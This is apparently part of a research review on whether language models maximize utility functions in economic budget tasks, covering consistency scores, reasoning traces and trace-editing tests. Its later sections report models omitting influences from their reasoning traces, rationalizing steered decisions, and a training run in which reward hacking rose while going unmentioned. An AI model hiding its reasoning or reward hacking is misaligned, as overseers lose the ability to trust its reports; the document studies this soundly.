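Some sample answers in the paper's appendix support this reading. In the time task, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for an allocation and a reason before the scored rounds began. When a point returned 0.80 dollars today or 0.20 dollars in a month, the model put 75 points on today and 25 on next month. When the researchers wrote the same rates as 1.25 points and 5 points per dollar, it put 40 on today and 60 on next month. Both times it explained the split as a balance between immediate and future returns, without mentioning a utility function. GARP wouldn't count this pair of answers as a contradiction, because both bundles use the full budget and the chooser could have been indifferent between them. The contradictions appear only when answers at other prices are included.

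### The same split in four domains

In the standard version of the task, Chen and colleagues also estimated which utility function best fit the choices, using the family described earlier with one addition. The parameter α is the weight on one of the two payoffs, and 1 − α is the weight on the other. With unequal weights, the best split becomes

s_A / s_B = (α / (1 − α))^(1/(1−ρ)) × (r_A / r_B)^(ρ/(1−ρ))

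At α = 0.5 the first factor is 1, and at ρ = 0.5 the second is the ratio of the rates. The last two columns below come from putting the paper's published estimates into this formula. The paper does not report these values.

| Domain | α | ρ | Exponent on the ratio of rates | Points on the better rate, at 0.80 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.95 | 80 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.87 | 78 |
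| Self and stranger | 0.512 | 0.520 | 1.08 | 83 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.96 | 79 |
| Split in proportion to the rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 80 |

(α is the weight on the larger payoff, on today, on oneself and on meat, and the last column assumes that the better rate goes to the same side.)

In all four domains, GPT-3.5 split the points roughly in proportion to the rates. In the sample answers, at rates of 0.80 and 0.20, it kept 80 points for itself and gave 20 to the stranger, and in the time task it split them 75 and 25.

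The estimates for people are quite different. Their ρ ranges from 0.330 in the task with a stranger to 0.981 in the time task, and their α in the task with a stranger is 0.735, a heavy weight on themselves. If a point is worth $0.20 when kept and $0.80 when given to the stranger, the human estimates imply keeping about 70 points and GPT-3.5's about 20.

It seems more plausible that GPT-3.5 used one rule for turning two rates into two numbers, whatever the rates referred to, than that it had the same preferences about risk, waiting, generosity and food. The evidence is indirect, though. The estimates pool all the runs with a CCEI of at least 0.95, so individual runs may have followed other rules. Maximizing square-root utility also produces proportional splits, so the choices don't rule out a square-root preference in all four domains.

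GPT-3.5 apparently wasn't maximizing the expected payoff either, even though it could calculate it. When the researchers checked its understanding by asking what one risky split would return, it worked out the two possible payoffs and then averaged them without being asked.

### High scores without a derivation

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk task and the task with a stranger on four newer models, none of them a reasoning model. They restricted the scored answers to JSON, a format for structured data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000 in the risk task. In the task with a stranger, GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are much smaller and scored between 0.953 and 0.994.

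A model can look almost perfectly consistent without writing "assume log utility" and solving for the maximum. A reasoning model may still get there by writing out such a derivation, but the score alone is not evidence that it did.

The same study varied the format. In the standard condition the model answered one question at a time with the earlier dialogue included. In another it received all 25 questions at once, and in a third it chose from 21 options spaced 5 points apart:

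| Model | Risk: standard / all at once / options | Stranger: standard / all at once / options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.841 / 0.853 | 0.968 / 0.756 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.739 / 0.902 | 0.994 / 0.889 / 0.916 |

The format barely affected the two large models' scores but lowered the small models' scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that answering everything at once gives a model less opportunity to reason in sequence. Qwen's score also fell as the amounts of money grew. Every function in the textbook family gives the same split whether the stakes are 10 dollars or 10,000, so a model maximizing one of them would have no reason to become less consistent. Qwen's decline seems better explained by trouble with larger numbers than by a change in preferences.

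A large model could get a perfect score of 1 by splitting its points equally every time, without responding to the rates. In other games from the same study, GPT-4o always gave away 50 of 100 dollars, while DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half its money to a common pool and opened half the boxes in a game about risk. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) likewise find that most models favor equal splits when they divide money between themselves and someone else, although hiding the social context shifts their choices. The average scores can't show whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also halved their points in the budget task.

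Evidence from a different task also suggests that consistency doesn't require a derivation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose among assets described by their expected return and risk, and answered with a single token. Their rankings were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. They did worse when the menu changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These effects changed choices mainly when a model was nearly indifferent. The study gives no CCEI because the models chose from menus of separate assets rather than budget lines.

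### Expert personas and reasoning models

Only a few GARP tests have included reasoning models, and their results are hard to trust. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave the budget task to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and assigned it roles in the prompt. The basic version averaged a CCEI of 0.916, and a second version, labeled "new" in the paper, averaged 0.85. The model averaged 0.127 as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist.

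If the result is right, asking a model to think like an economist sharply reduces its consistency. Wen attributes this to over-specialization and suggests that the economist persona relies too heavily on theoretical assumptions. Function switching would be a more specific version of this explanation. The persona draws on utility maximization, game theory and cost-benefit analysis, and a model that used a different one in each round could contradict itself even if it applied each one correctly.

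But Wang and colleagues found no effect of personas on consistency. They tried 14 personas, including occupations, on four models and two tasks, and none of the 112 comparisons was significant. The two studies used different models and prompts, which could explain some of the disagreement, but hardly a gap this large.

Wen's own numbers also have problems. The table lists 3 GARP violations in 100 runs and an average CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5, and attributes both figures to Chen and colleagues, who report averages of 0.997 or higher. The two figures are also incompatible, because if at most three runs violated GARP, the other 97 scored 1 and the average can't be below 0.97. The persona scores are suspicious too. Random choosers in the Berkeley simulation averaged 0.60 over fifty rounds, so a score of 0.127 is worse than random and points to a problem with the data or the scoring.

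LIRIS may have miscalculated consistency in its own 25-round investment game. Its description calculates the budget by multiplying the points in each account by the account's rate of return, which treats a high return as a high price. If the code does the same, a model that always puts everything into the better account will score very low. At rates of 0.80 and 0.20 followed by 0.20 and 0.80, its CCEI would be 0.25 instead of the correct 1. A model that always splits the points equally would still score 1. LIRIS reports scores of 1.0 for GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but 0.15 to 0.83 for another version of DeepSeek-R1. That low-scoring version might simply have been maximizing its expected payoff. The same mistake could produce scores as low as Wen's, although nothing in Wen's paper confirms it.

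Neither study ran the same model with its reasoning turned off, and no published GARP test appears to have made that comparison. Andrews reviews such tests in an August 2026 paper and mentions no such comparison. The closest evidence is *Sparks of Rationality*, which finds that thinking before answering makes models comply better with the axioms of expected utility, though it doesn't use budget lines. More reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency, and *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* advises against relying on the highest reasoning settings alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that revealed-preference results for language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, so comparing a reasoning model from one study with an ordinary model from another would be a risky substitute.

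In the standard format, such a comparison could show little improvement, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already score at least 0.994 without a reasoning trace. Reasoning could more easily lower the score, if it led a model to reconsider its objective in each round instead of splitting the points the same way every time.

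## What models write and do when they reason about economic choices

No published study appears to have counted how often utility functions appear in reasoning traces from budget-allocation, consumer-choice or portfolio tasks. In a review of the main GARP tests of language models, Andrews describes the choices and scores but does not mention anyone coding the reasoning.

Most studies of related tasks look only at the models' choices and infer the method from them, which is risky when different methods can lead to the same choice. A few studies classify the explanations that models give on request, and one paper prints complete reasoning traces.

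### Reasons given for a portfolio

*Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025), a stock-picking study, comes closest to a budget-allocation task in which models explain their choices. Twelve models each picked stocks from eleven sectors of the S&P 500, then divided a hypothetical portfolio among those stocks. The prompt asked for weights that might beat the sector index and for the "underlying strategy or logic" behind them. The researchers ran this step five times per sector and recorded which reasons each model gave.

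All twelve models favored market leaders and growing companies, mentioned risk management, and gave less weight to weak firms. Several described a "barbell", which combines aggressive and defensive stocks. These ideas come from fund management rather than consumer theory. The closest thing to a utility function was a composite score of several factors, which only o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini used. All three are reasoning models, but so is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which didn't use one. A composite score ranks stocks rather than whole portfolios, and a model that simply sets its weights in proportion to the scores is following a decision rule.

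This is only weak evidence that models avoid textbook utility functions. The researchers read explanations they had asked the models for, not reasoning traces, and recorded whether a model used a reason but not how often. The prompt also gave the models a goal, to beat the index. And models can draw on a lot of published commentary about real stocks, whereas a task with two unnamed accounts and exchange rates looks much more like an exercise.

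### Traces that supply a missing premise

*Sparks of Rationality* prints several complete traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one, the model has to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, or say that it is indifferent. It writes that money today can earn interest but that the question gives no interest rate, so it tries two of its own. At 5 percent a day, the options are equal. At 0.05 percent a day, $100 grows to only $100.05, so waiting is better. (The model equates this second rate with 6 percent a year, but it is closer to 20.) The model calls the 5 percent rate unrealistic, which should settle the question in favor of waiting, but it keeps returning to the missing rate and finally answers "Indifferent".

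This is close to the behavior at issue, because the model fills a gap in the question with a premise from a finance textbook, but the model never adopts that premise. Anyone counting such traces would need to separate those in which the model only mentions economics from those in which it adopts an assumption and uses it to solve the problem.

In another trace, the model is asked whether it prefers $20 or $30. It writes that as an AI it has no personal preferences and that the user might be testing it, and concludes that it should respond with "Indifferent". Its final answer is nevertheless B, the $30.

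Two traces from the smaller Qwen3-4B concern a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble that saves five lives with a 25 percent chance and three lives otherwise. The researchers had told the model to pretend to be afraid in one case and angry in the other. In both traces, the model mentions utilitarianism and correctly calculates that the gamble saves 3.5 lives on average, but this reasoning did not determine its answer. It chose the gamble when told to be angry. When told to be afraid, it chose to save one life, which is worse than either outcome of the gamble.

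The researchers picked these traces to illustrate the effects of emotional prompts, so they give no idea of how common such reasoning is.

### A pull toward expected payoff

Larger studies suggest that reasoning models tend to favor the highest expected payoff, although nearly all of these studies infer this from the models' choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* had 20 models and 360 people choose between pairs of gambles, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this agent was between 0.86 and 1 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because the researchers deliberately chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. The study also used only three basic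 pairs of gambles, presented in different ways.

Most models moved closer to the expected-payoff agent when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved conversational models away again, which suggests that writing out the math is not enough to cause the shift. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed, perhaps because they had already reasoned before giving the requested explanation.

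The study also fitted a utility curve to each model's choices. The three reasoning models had curvatures between 0.81 and 0.87, a little below the 1 of an expected-payoff maximizer. In a budget-allocation task with rates of 1 and 0.5, someone with a curvature in that range would put 95 to 99 of the 100 points in the better account. But the conversational models had similar curvatures, from 0.79 to 0.93, and so did people, at 0.87. In this fit, the reasoning models differed in how reliably they picked the option that the curve favored. They may therefore come close to maximizing expected payoff because their choices are steadier, more than because they have a different attitude to risk. That reading is shaky, because a second version of the fit put the human curvature at 0.04.

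*Sparks of Rationality* finds a similar pattern in choices between a sure amount and a gamble worth 5 to 15 percent more or less on average. The prompts for this task stated no objective. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B almost always took the option with the higher expected value, and its fitted curvature was about 1. Models without a thinking mode, or with it turned off, often barely responded to the difference in expected value.

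The paper's better-known result, that thinking models comply more with the axioms of expected utility, is weaker evidence about open tasks. The prompts for two of the axioms, continuity and independence, told the model to maximize its monetary gain. To test continuity, the researchers offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A model complies if it switches from the sure amount to the gamble only once. Independence concerns adding the same third gamble to both options. On these two axioms, a high score shows that a model can carry out a stated objective. The tests of completeness and transitivity generally left the objective open.

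The pull toward expected payoff also appears when a model predicts what other people will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices between gambles. They asked models to predict a participant's choice, either directly or with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how closely the predictions tracked the option with the higher expected value:

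| Chooser | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | |

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choice itself, in the role of a participant, the correlation with chain of thought was 0.90. GPT-4o therefore gave much the same answers whether it was choosing or predicting someone else's choice. That is what one would expect if it treats a gamble as a prompt to calculate expected value, whoever is supposed to be choosing. (Asking GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose brought its answers closer to those of people.)

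Not every result fits this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of succeeding at a contract and then accepted or declined it. The researchers inferred an as-if utility function for each model from these decisions, and every model came out risk-averse. These functions describe the models' choices and may not reflect how the models made them. In some of the tasks in *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B also failed to maximize expected payoff. It strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds, and it quoted lower prices for selling an object than for buying it.

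*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* is the study that comes closest to classifying models' written reasoning by its objective. A single prompt asked for both a decision and a rationale, and two language models then judged whether each rationale calculated expected value. The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for civilian scenarios and 0.92 for military ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But models that calculated expected value were about as easily swayed by the wording of a scenario as those that didn't. In a scenario set at the end of a championship game, the models chose the safest tactic 89 percent of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest 86 percent of the time when their team was behind, even though the tactics were designed to have equal expected value. OpenAI's o3, which often did the calculation, shifted about as much as the others.

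Huang and colleagues similarly found that models tend to use whatever number a task provides. Besides shortening the St. Petersburg game, they offered 100 plays with a cap of $100, and about half of the 28 models bid exactly $100. Prompting models to think like a human decision maker often lowered their bids but left most of these patterns in place. The models answered only with numbers, so we again have to infer how they chose their bids.

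If reasoning models carry this tendency over to budget-allocation tasks, they should put everything in the better account rather than assume log utility and split the points equally. These studies therefore give little support to the log-utility hypothesis. However, the option with the higher expected value often looks reasonable in a choice between two gambles, whereas maximizing the expected payoff in a budget-allocation task means ending up with nothing half the time. A model that accounts for this may use a more cautious utility function.

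### Choosing and pricing the same gambles

A model that applied one utility function throughout would rank two gambles the same way whether it was choosing between them or pricing them. The 2026 experiment behind the earlier warning about high reasoning settings tested whether models do this, using 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each main pair contained a safer gamble, with a likely but modest prize, and a riskier one, with an unlikely but large prize. In separate calls with no shared memory, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

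The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a reversal that psychologists first documented in people in the 1970s. The table gives the averages for the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
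| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Mistakes were rare when one gamble was better in every respect, so a general inability to compare gambles can't explain the result.

Some of the remaining inconsistency, however, could come from models that were maximizing expected payoff, because the experiment counts equal prices as half a disagreement. Some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, and a model that priced every gamble at its expected value would score 50 percent disagreement on those pairs whichever gamble it chose. If it also chose the safer gamble whenever the values were tied, the entire 50 percent would fall in the first row of the table.

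Apart from such ties, the reversals suggest that models use different methods for choosing and pricing. A GARP test on budget lines would not detect this, because every round involves the same kind of task. A model could score a perfect 1 on that test and still rank the same gambles differently when pricing them than when choosing between them.

### Payoff maximization in social games

Some reasoning models also cite their own payoff when other people's money is at stake. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven model-run players play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pool, which grows by 60 percent and is split equally among its members. In a pool of seven, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one contributed, but everyone does better if everyone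 contributes. Players also choose between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't.

The prompts gave the rules but no goal, which left the task open. The models were also asked to justify each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into categories such as payoff maximization, free-riding and concern for the group. The categories therefore describe explanations the models gave on request, not their hidden traces.

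| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models gave less than the others, and o1-mini's contributions collapsed over time. Players whose contributions declined this way cited free-riding 28 percentage points more often than players that became more cooperative, and they cited the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, 32 points more often. In one justification, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

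But o3-mini gave more at each higher reasoning setting, although the highest setting had only one run. At the low and medium settings it mostly gave about 10 tokens, half of what it had, which looks more like following a fixed rule than maximizing its payoff.

A model's stated objective also predicted its action poorly. Llama-3.3-70B contributed all 20 tokens, writing that this would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and that generosity might bring rewards from other players. o1-mini stated almost the same objective but took the opposite action. A coder who recorded only the words "maximize my payoff" would put the two models in the same category.

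Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, show the same problem by counting words. They studied Qwen 2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, in the dictator game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say. They steered the model toward or away from altruism by changing its internal activity, and asked for a decision with a brief justification. The word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per response without steering, 1.5 times with strong steering away from altruism, and 0.02 times with equally strong steering toward it.

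The unsteered model gave away $15 on average. This is somewhat less than people give, which is typically 20 to 30 percent according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Strong steering toward altruism raised the average to $55. Weak steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond a certain strength its gifts rose again. The count of 1.5 comes from that stronger range, so heavy use of the word "utility" did not coincide with the smallest gifts. Sun and Zhang observe that what the model says and what it does can differ under steering.

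### How to code a trace

A useful coding scheme has to record more than whether a trace mentions utility. The two invented traces below respond to a round in which a point returns $0.80 in account A and $0.40 in account B, with equal chances.

> *Invented trace using log utility:* No objective is given, so I'll assume log utility. The accounts are equally likely, so I'll weight them equally and maximize ½ ln(0.8a) + ½ ln(0.4(100 − a)). Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 50, so I'll put 50 in A and 50 in B.

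> *Invented 60-40 trace:* Putting everything in A maximizes expected value, but then I could end up with nothing. Square-root utility would give about 67 and 33, and log utility would give 50 and 50. A balanced split seems best. I'll put 60 in A and 40 in B.

A coder would record six things about each:

| Item | Log trace | 60-40 trace |
|---|---|---|
| Form named | Log utility | Expected payoff, square root and log |
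| Parameters set | Equal weights | None stated |
| Reason given | Equal odds, for the weights only | Avoiding a payoff of nothing |
| Alternatives considered | None | Three functions compared |
| Solution followed | Yes | No |
| Same form in the next round | Requires the next trace | Requires the next trace |

Only the log trace includes every step of imposing a utility function. The 60-40 trace contains more economics but ends with a verbal judgment. The consistency score can't distinguish the two traces, because a 60-40 split at these rates also exactly maximizes a utility function with a curvature of about 0.37. If the model's later answers also fit that function, an analyst would attribute to the model a utility function that never appeared in its traces.

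The coder should record a model's reasons for the form of the utility function separately from its reasons for the parameters. In the log trace, the equal odds justify the equal weights, but the model gives no reason for the logarithm. When a model gives a reason for the form, the coder should note whether that reason is ease of solution, convention, what the user probably wants, or the outcomes themselves.

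To check whether the model followed its solution, researchers should recompute the maximum from the stated utility function and rates and compare it with the final allocation, allowing a point or so for rounding. A match doesn't show that the derivation produced the answer. Hiding the final allocation from the coders until they have recorded the utility function would help, because someone who sees a 50-50 answer may read log utility into a vague trace.

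The coding scheme needs separate categories for traces that use decision rules, verbal weighing or immediate answers instead of a utility function. Otherwise it will exaggerate how often models optimize. The high agreement in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* suggests that language models can do much of the coding, but the coders there answered a single yes-or-no question. Two language models may also make the same mistakes, so people should code a sample. The researchers need complete traces too, so open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 are more suitable than models whose developers show only summaries.

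The last item, whether the model uses the same form in the next round, bears most directly on GARP. Coders should compare the function's weights as well as its name, because a change in either can produce a violation. They should also mark rounds in which the model just writes "same as before", because it may be applying its earlier function to the new rates or copying its earlier numbers. Coders can tell which only in rounds where the two would give different allocations.

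## Whether the written derivation produces the allocation

When a model derives a 50/50 split from log utility in its trace, it may have needed the derivation to reach that split, or it may have chosen the split first and written a derivation to match. Something absent from the trace, such as a tendency to treat equal chances equally, could also have led the model to both log utility and the even split.

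### The trace-editing test

A researcher can test these explanations by editing the trace. Suppose the model has 100 points to divide, and each point returns 1 dollar in account A or 0.50 dollars in account B. The researcher stops the model just after it writes "I'll assume log utility", replaces those words with "I'll maximize the expected payoff", and lets the model continue. The best split under log utility is 50 points in each account, while maximizing the expected payoff puts all 100 in A. If the derivation produces the allocation, the answer should move from 50/50 to 100/0. If the model had already settled on 50/50, the answer should stay close to that, perhaps after the model writes that putting everything in one account is too risky.

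An unstated habit could produce either result. If the habit affects only which function the model writes down, the edit removes its effect and the answer moves to 100/0. If the habit also influences the split directly, the answer stays near 50/50, as it would after an early decision. To distinguish a habit from an early decision, a researcher can leave the function alone, nudge the model toward 100/0 before the trace begins, and see which function it writes down.

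| How the model reached 50/50 | Edit log utility to expected payoff | Push the decision toward 100/0 before the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The derivation produced it | Moves to 100/0 | Still names log utility and returns to 50/50 |
| The model decided first | Stays near 50/50 | Names a function that gives 100/0 |
| An unstated habit led to both | 100/0 if the habit works only through the function, otherwise near 50/50 | Still names log utility |

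In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity along a direction associated with the decision whether to call an external tool. This flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often rationalized the new decision in their traces instead of arguing against it. For tool calls, then, the reasoning can follow the decision.

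A move to 100/0 shows that the named function can control the split, but not that it did so in the original run. A model that leaned toward 50/50 and picked log utility to match might still follow the edited line. The researcher should also stop the trace just before the model names a function and ask for the split. If the model already answers 50/50 nearly every time, the function probably wasn't needed to produce that split.

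Other edits would serve as controls. Replacing log utility with equal-weight Cobb-Douglas shouldn't change the allocation, while square-root utility should give 67/33 and Leontief 33/67. A model that produces all three results is using the written function, not just reacting to the edit.

### What happens when researchers edit traces

No published study appears to have run this test on budget-allocation traces. In the nearest experiment, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*) inserted text into the traces of three models as they answered questions that, like an open budget task, have no single correct answer. The 50 questions asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and each had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein. The inserted text told the model to leave that item out, either for an extreme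 reason (hatred of humans) or for a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing.

| Model | Item included: no insertion / extreme / plausible | Admitted the inserted reason: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% / 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% / 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
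| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% / 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Text in the trace clearly can change an answer. But the inserted text specified what the models should leave out, whereas "I'll maximize the expected payoff" supplies only a premise, and the model still has to work out the split. The budget version would therefore be a harder test of whether the derivation affects the allocation. The follow-up answers also suggest that asking a model afterwards why it chose log utility would be unreliable, since these models usually gave reasons unrelated to the one in their own trace.

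The edit has to remove any split already stated in the trace. If "so 50 each" remained, a small model might copy the 50, and the allocation would look as if it had been fixed early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports this kind of copying in math problems. Researchers often corrupt part of a written solution and treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of how much that part mattered. In a 3-billion-parameter model, corrupting the final third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that third included the line stating the answer, but by only 4 points after Garcia removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1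 percent.

Editing also requires access to the full trace. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their developers don't make the raw reasoning public. Where a provider shows only a summary, researchers can't edit the original trace and let the model continue, and they can't be sure that a phrase in the summary, such as "assume log utility", appeared in the original. They can still vary how much some models reason. Google Cloud's documentation describes a "minimal" thinking level for some Gemini models that is as close as possible to no thinking, so researchers could compare the splits produced at that level with those produced at higher levels.

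Even a complete trace may not contain all of the reasoning. According to press reports summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Several studies have measured when a model settles on its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted traces after every sentence and made the model answer at once. They also collected an answer before any reasoning, which is the comparison a budget experiment would need. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from that starting point to the end of the trace, across five open models, one of them at two reasoning settings:

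| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% |
| Numerical answer to a math problem | 8–31% |

The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries, doesn't show these differences. Budget splits may not belong in the bottom row with the math problems, though both have numerical answers. The math problems generally required a calculation, and a model can produce "50 and 50" without one.

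Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar divide between easy and hard questions. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer partway through a trace. They also had a second language model predict the answer from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from start to finish, though the text read as if the model were still deciding. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

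Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have an answer sooner on the same questions. If a small model has to calculate its answer to a budget task, that may therefore be weak evidence that a frontier model does too.

Some results suggest that models do not always decide before they write the trace. Garcia's probes detected early commitment in fewer than 5 percent of cases on math problems. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain, and could barely predict their decision from internal activity three-quarters of the way through the trace. The prediction score was 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, about the same as for a baseline that used only text. The score rose to 0.976 at the end of the trace, but the paper cautions that a probe at that point may simply be detecting what the model has just written.

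The answer may also become fixed partway through the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that models typically commit after a single pivotal step, and that later hedging and checking barely change the probability of the final answer. In a budget trace, the pivotal step could be the sentence that names the utility function. A model that has learned that log utility gives an even split has its answer as soon as it writes "log utility", and the calculus that follows doesn't change it. The trace-editing test would still move the answer to 100/0, as it should, because the function determined the split even without the algebra.

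### Whether two accounts require written steps

A common defense of traces is that they are more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without them, because at least some of the written steps must then contribute to the answer. The contrast between recall and graduate-level science in *Reasoning Theater* supports this.

That defense mostly doesn't apply to the standard budget task because the task is too easy. Log utility and expected payoff take almost no calculation, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly consistent without any reasoning trace. A model could therefore write an elaborate derivation in such a task without needing it to choose an allocation.

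Researchers could make the calculation harder. Suppose account A pays with probability 0.7, the rates are 0.90 and 0.40, and the model adopts a utility function with a curvature of ⅓. The best split is then about 84 and 16, which few choosers would guess. Three or more accounts with minimum purchases would be harder still. If a small model consistently finds such splits when it writes out the steps but misses them when it doesn't, the written steps probably produce the allocation.

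That would make the arithmetic in the trace more trustworthy, but not the choice of function. A model might need to write out the steps to work out the allocation for a curvature of ⅓, and still have picked ⅓ for reasons it never wrote down.

### Influences that traces leave out

Hint studies measure how often models omit an influence by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning models often leave the hint out. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reported a larger study of 12 open models, with 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8 percent of these cases, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. More often, the model mentioned the hint in the trace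 but not in the answer, as it did in 72.2 percent of cases with one type of hint. Traces are therefore better evidence of what influenced a model than the explanations that come with its answers.

Measured faithfulness rates depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports overall faithfulness of 69.7 percent using one language model as the judge and 82.6 percent using keyword patterns combined with another model.

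An unstated influence on a budget allocation would also be harder to spot than a planted hint. The researchers in these studies knew which hint to look for, but they would not know in advance whether a model was influenced by a habit of splitting things equally, or by the impression that a prompt comes from an economist. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences, with the effect building up without being obvious in any one of them. A leaning toward moderate gambles could work the same way, making each cautious consideration a little more likely until log utility seems the natural choice.

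Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking (shortcuts that earn credit without properly doing the task) became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

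If training favored reasoning that looks rigorous, a model could learn to write "assume log utility" more often without changing how it splits the budget. However, utility functions are not reward hacks, and no developer is known to reward economic derivations in traces.

### Credit for explaining a decision

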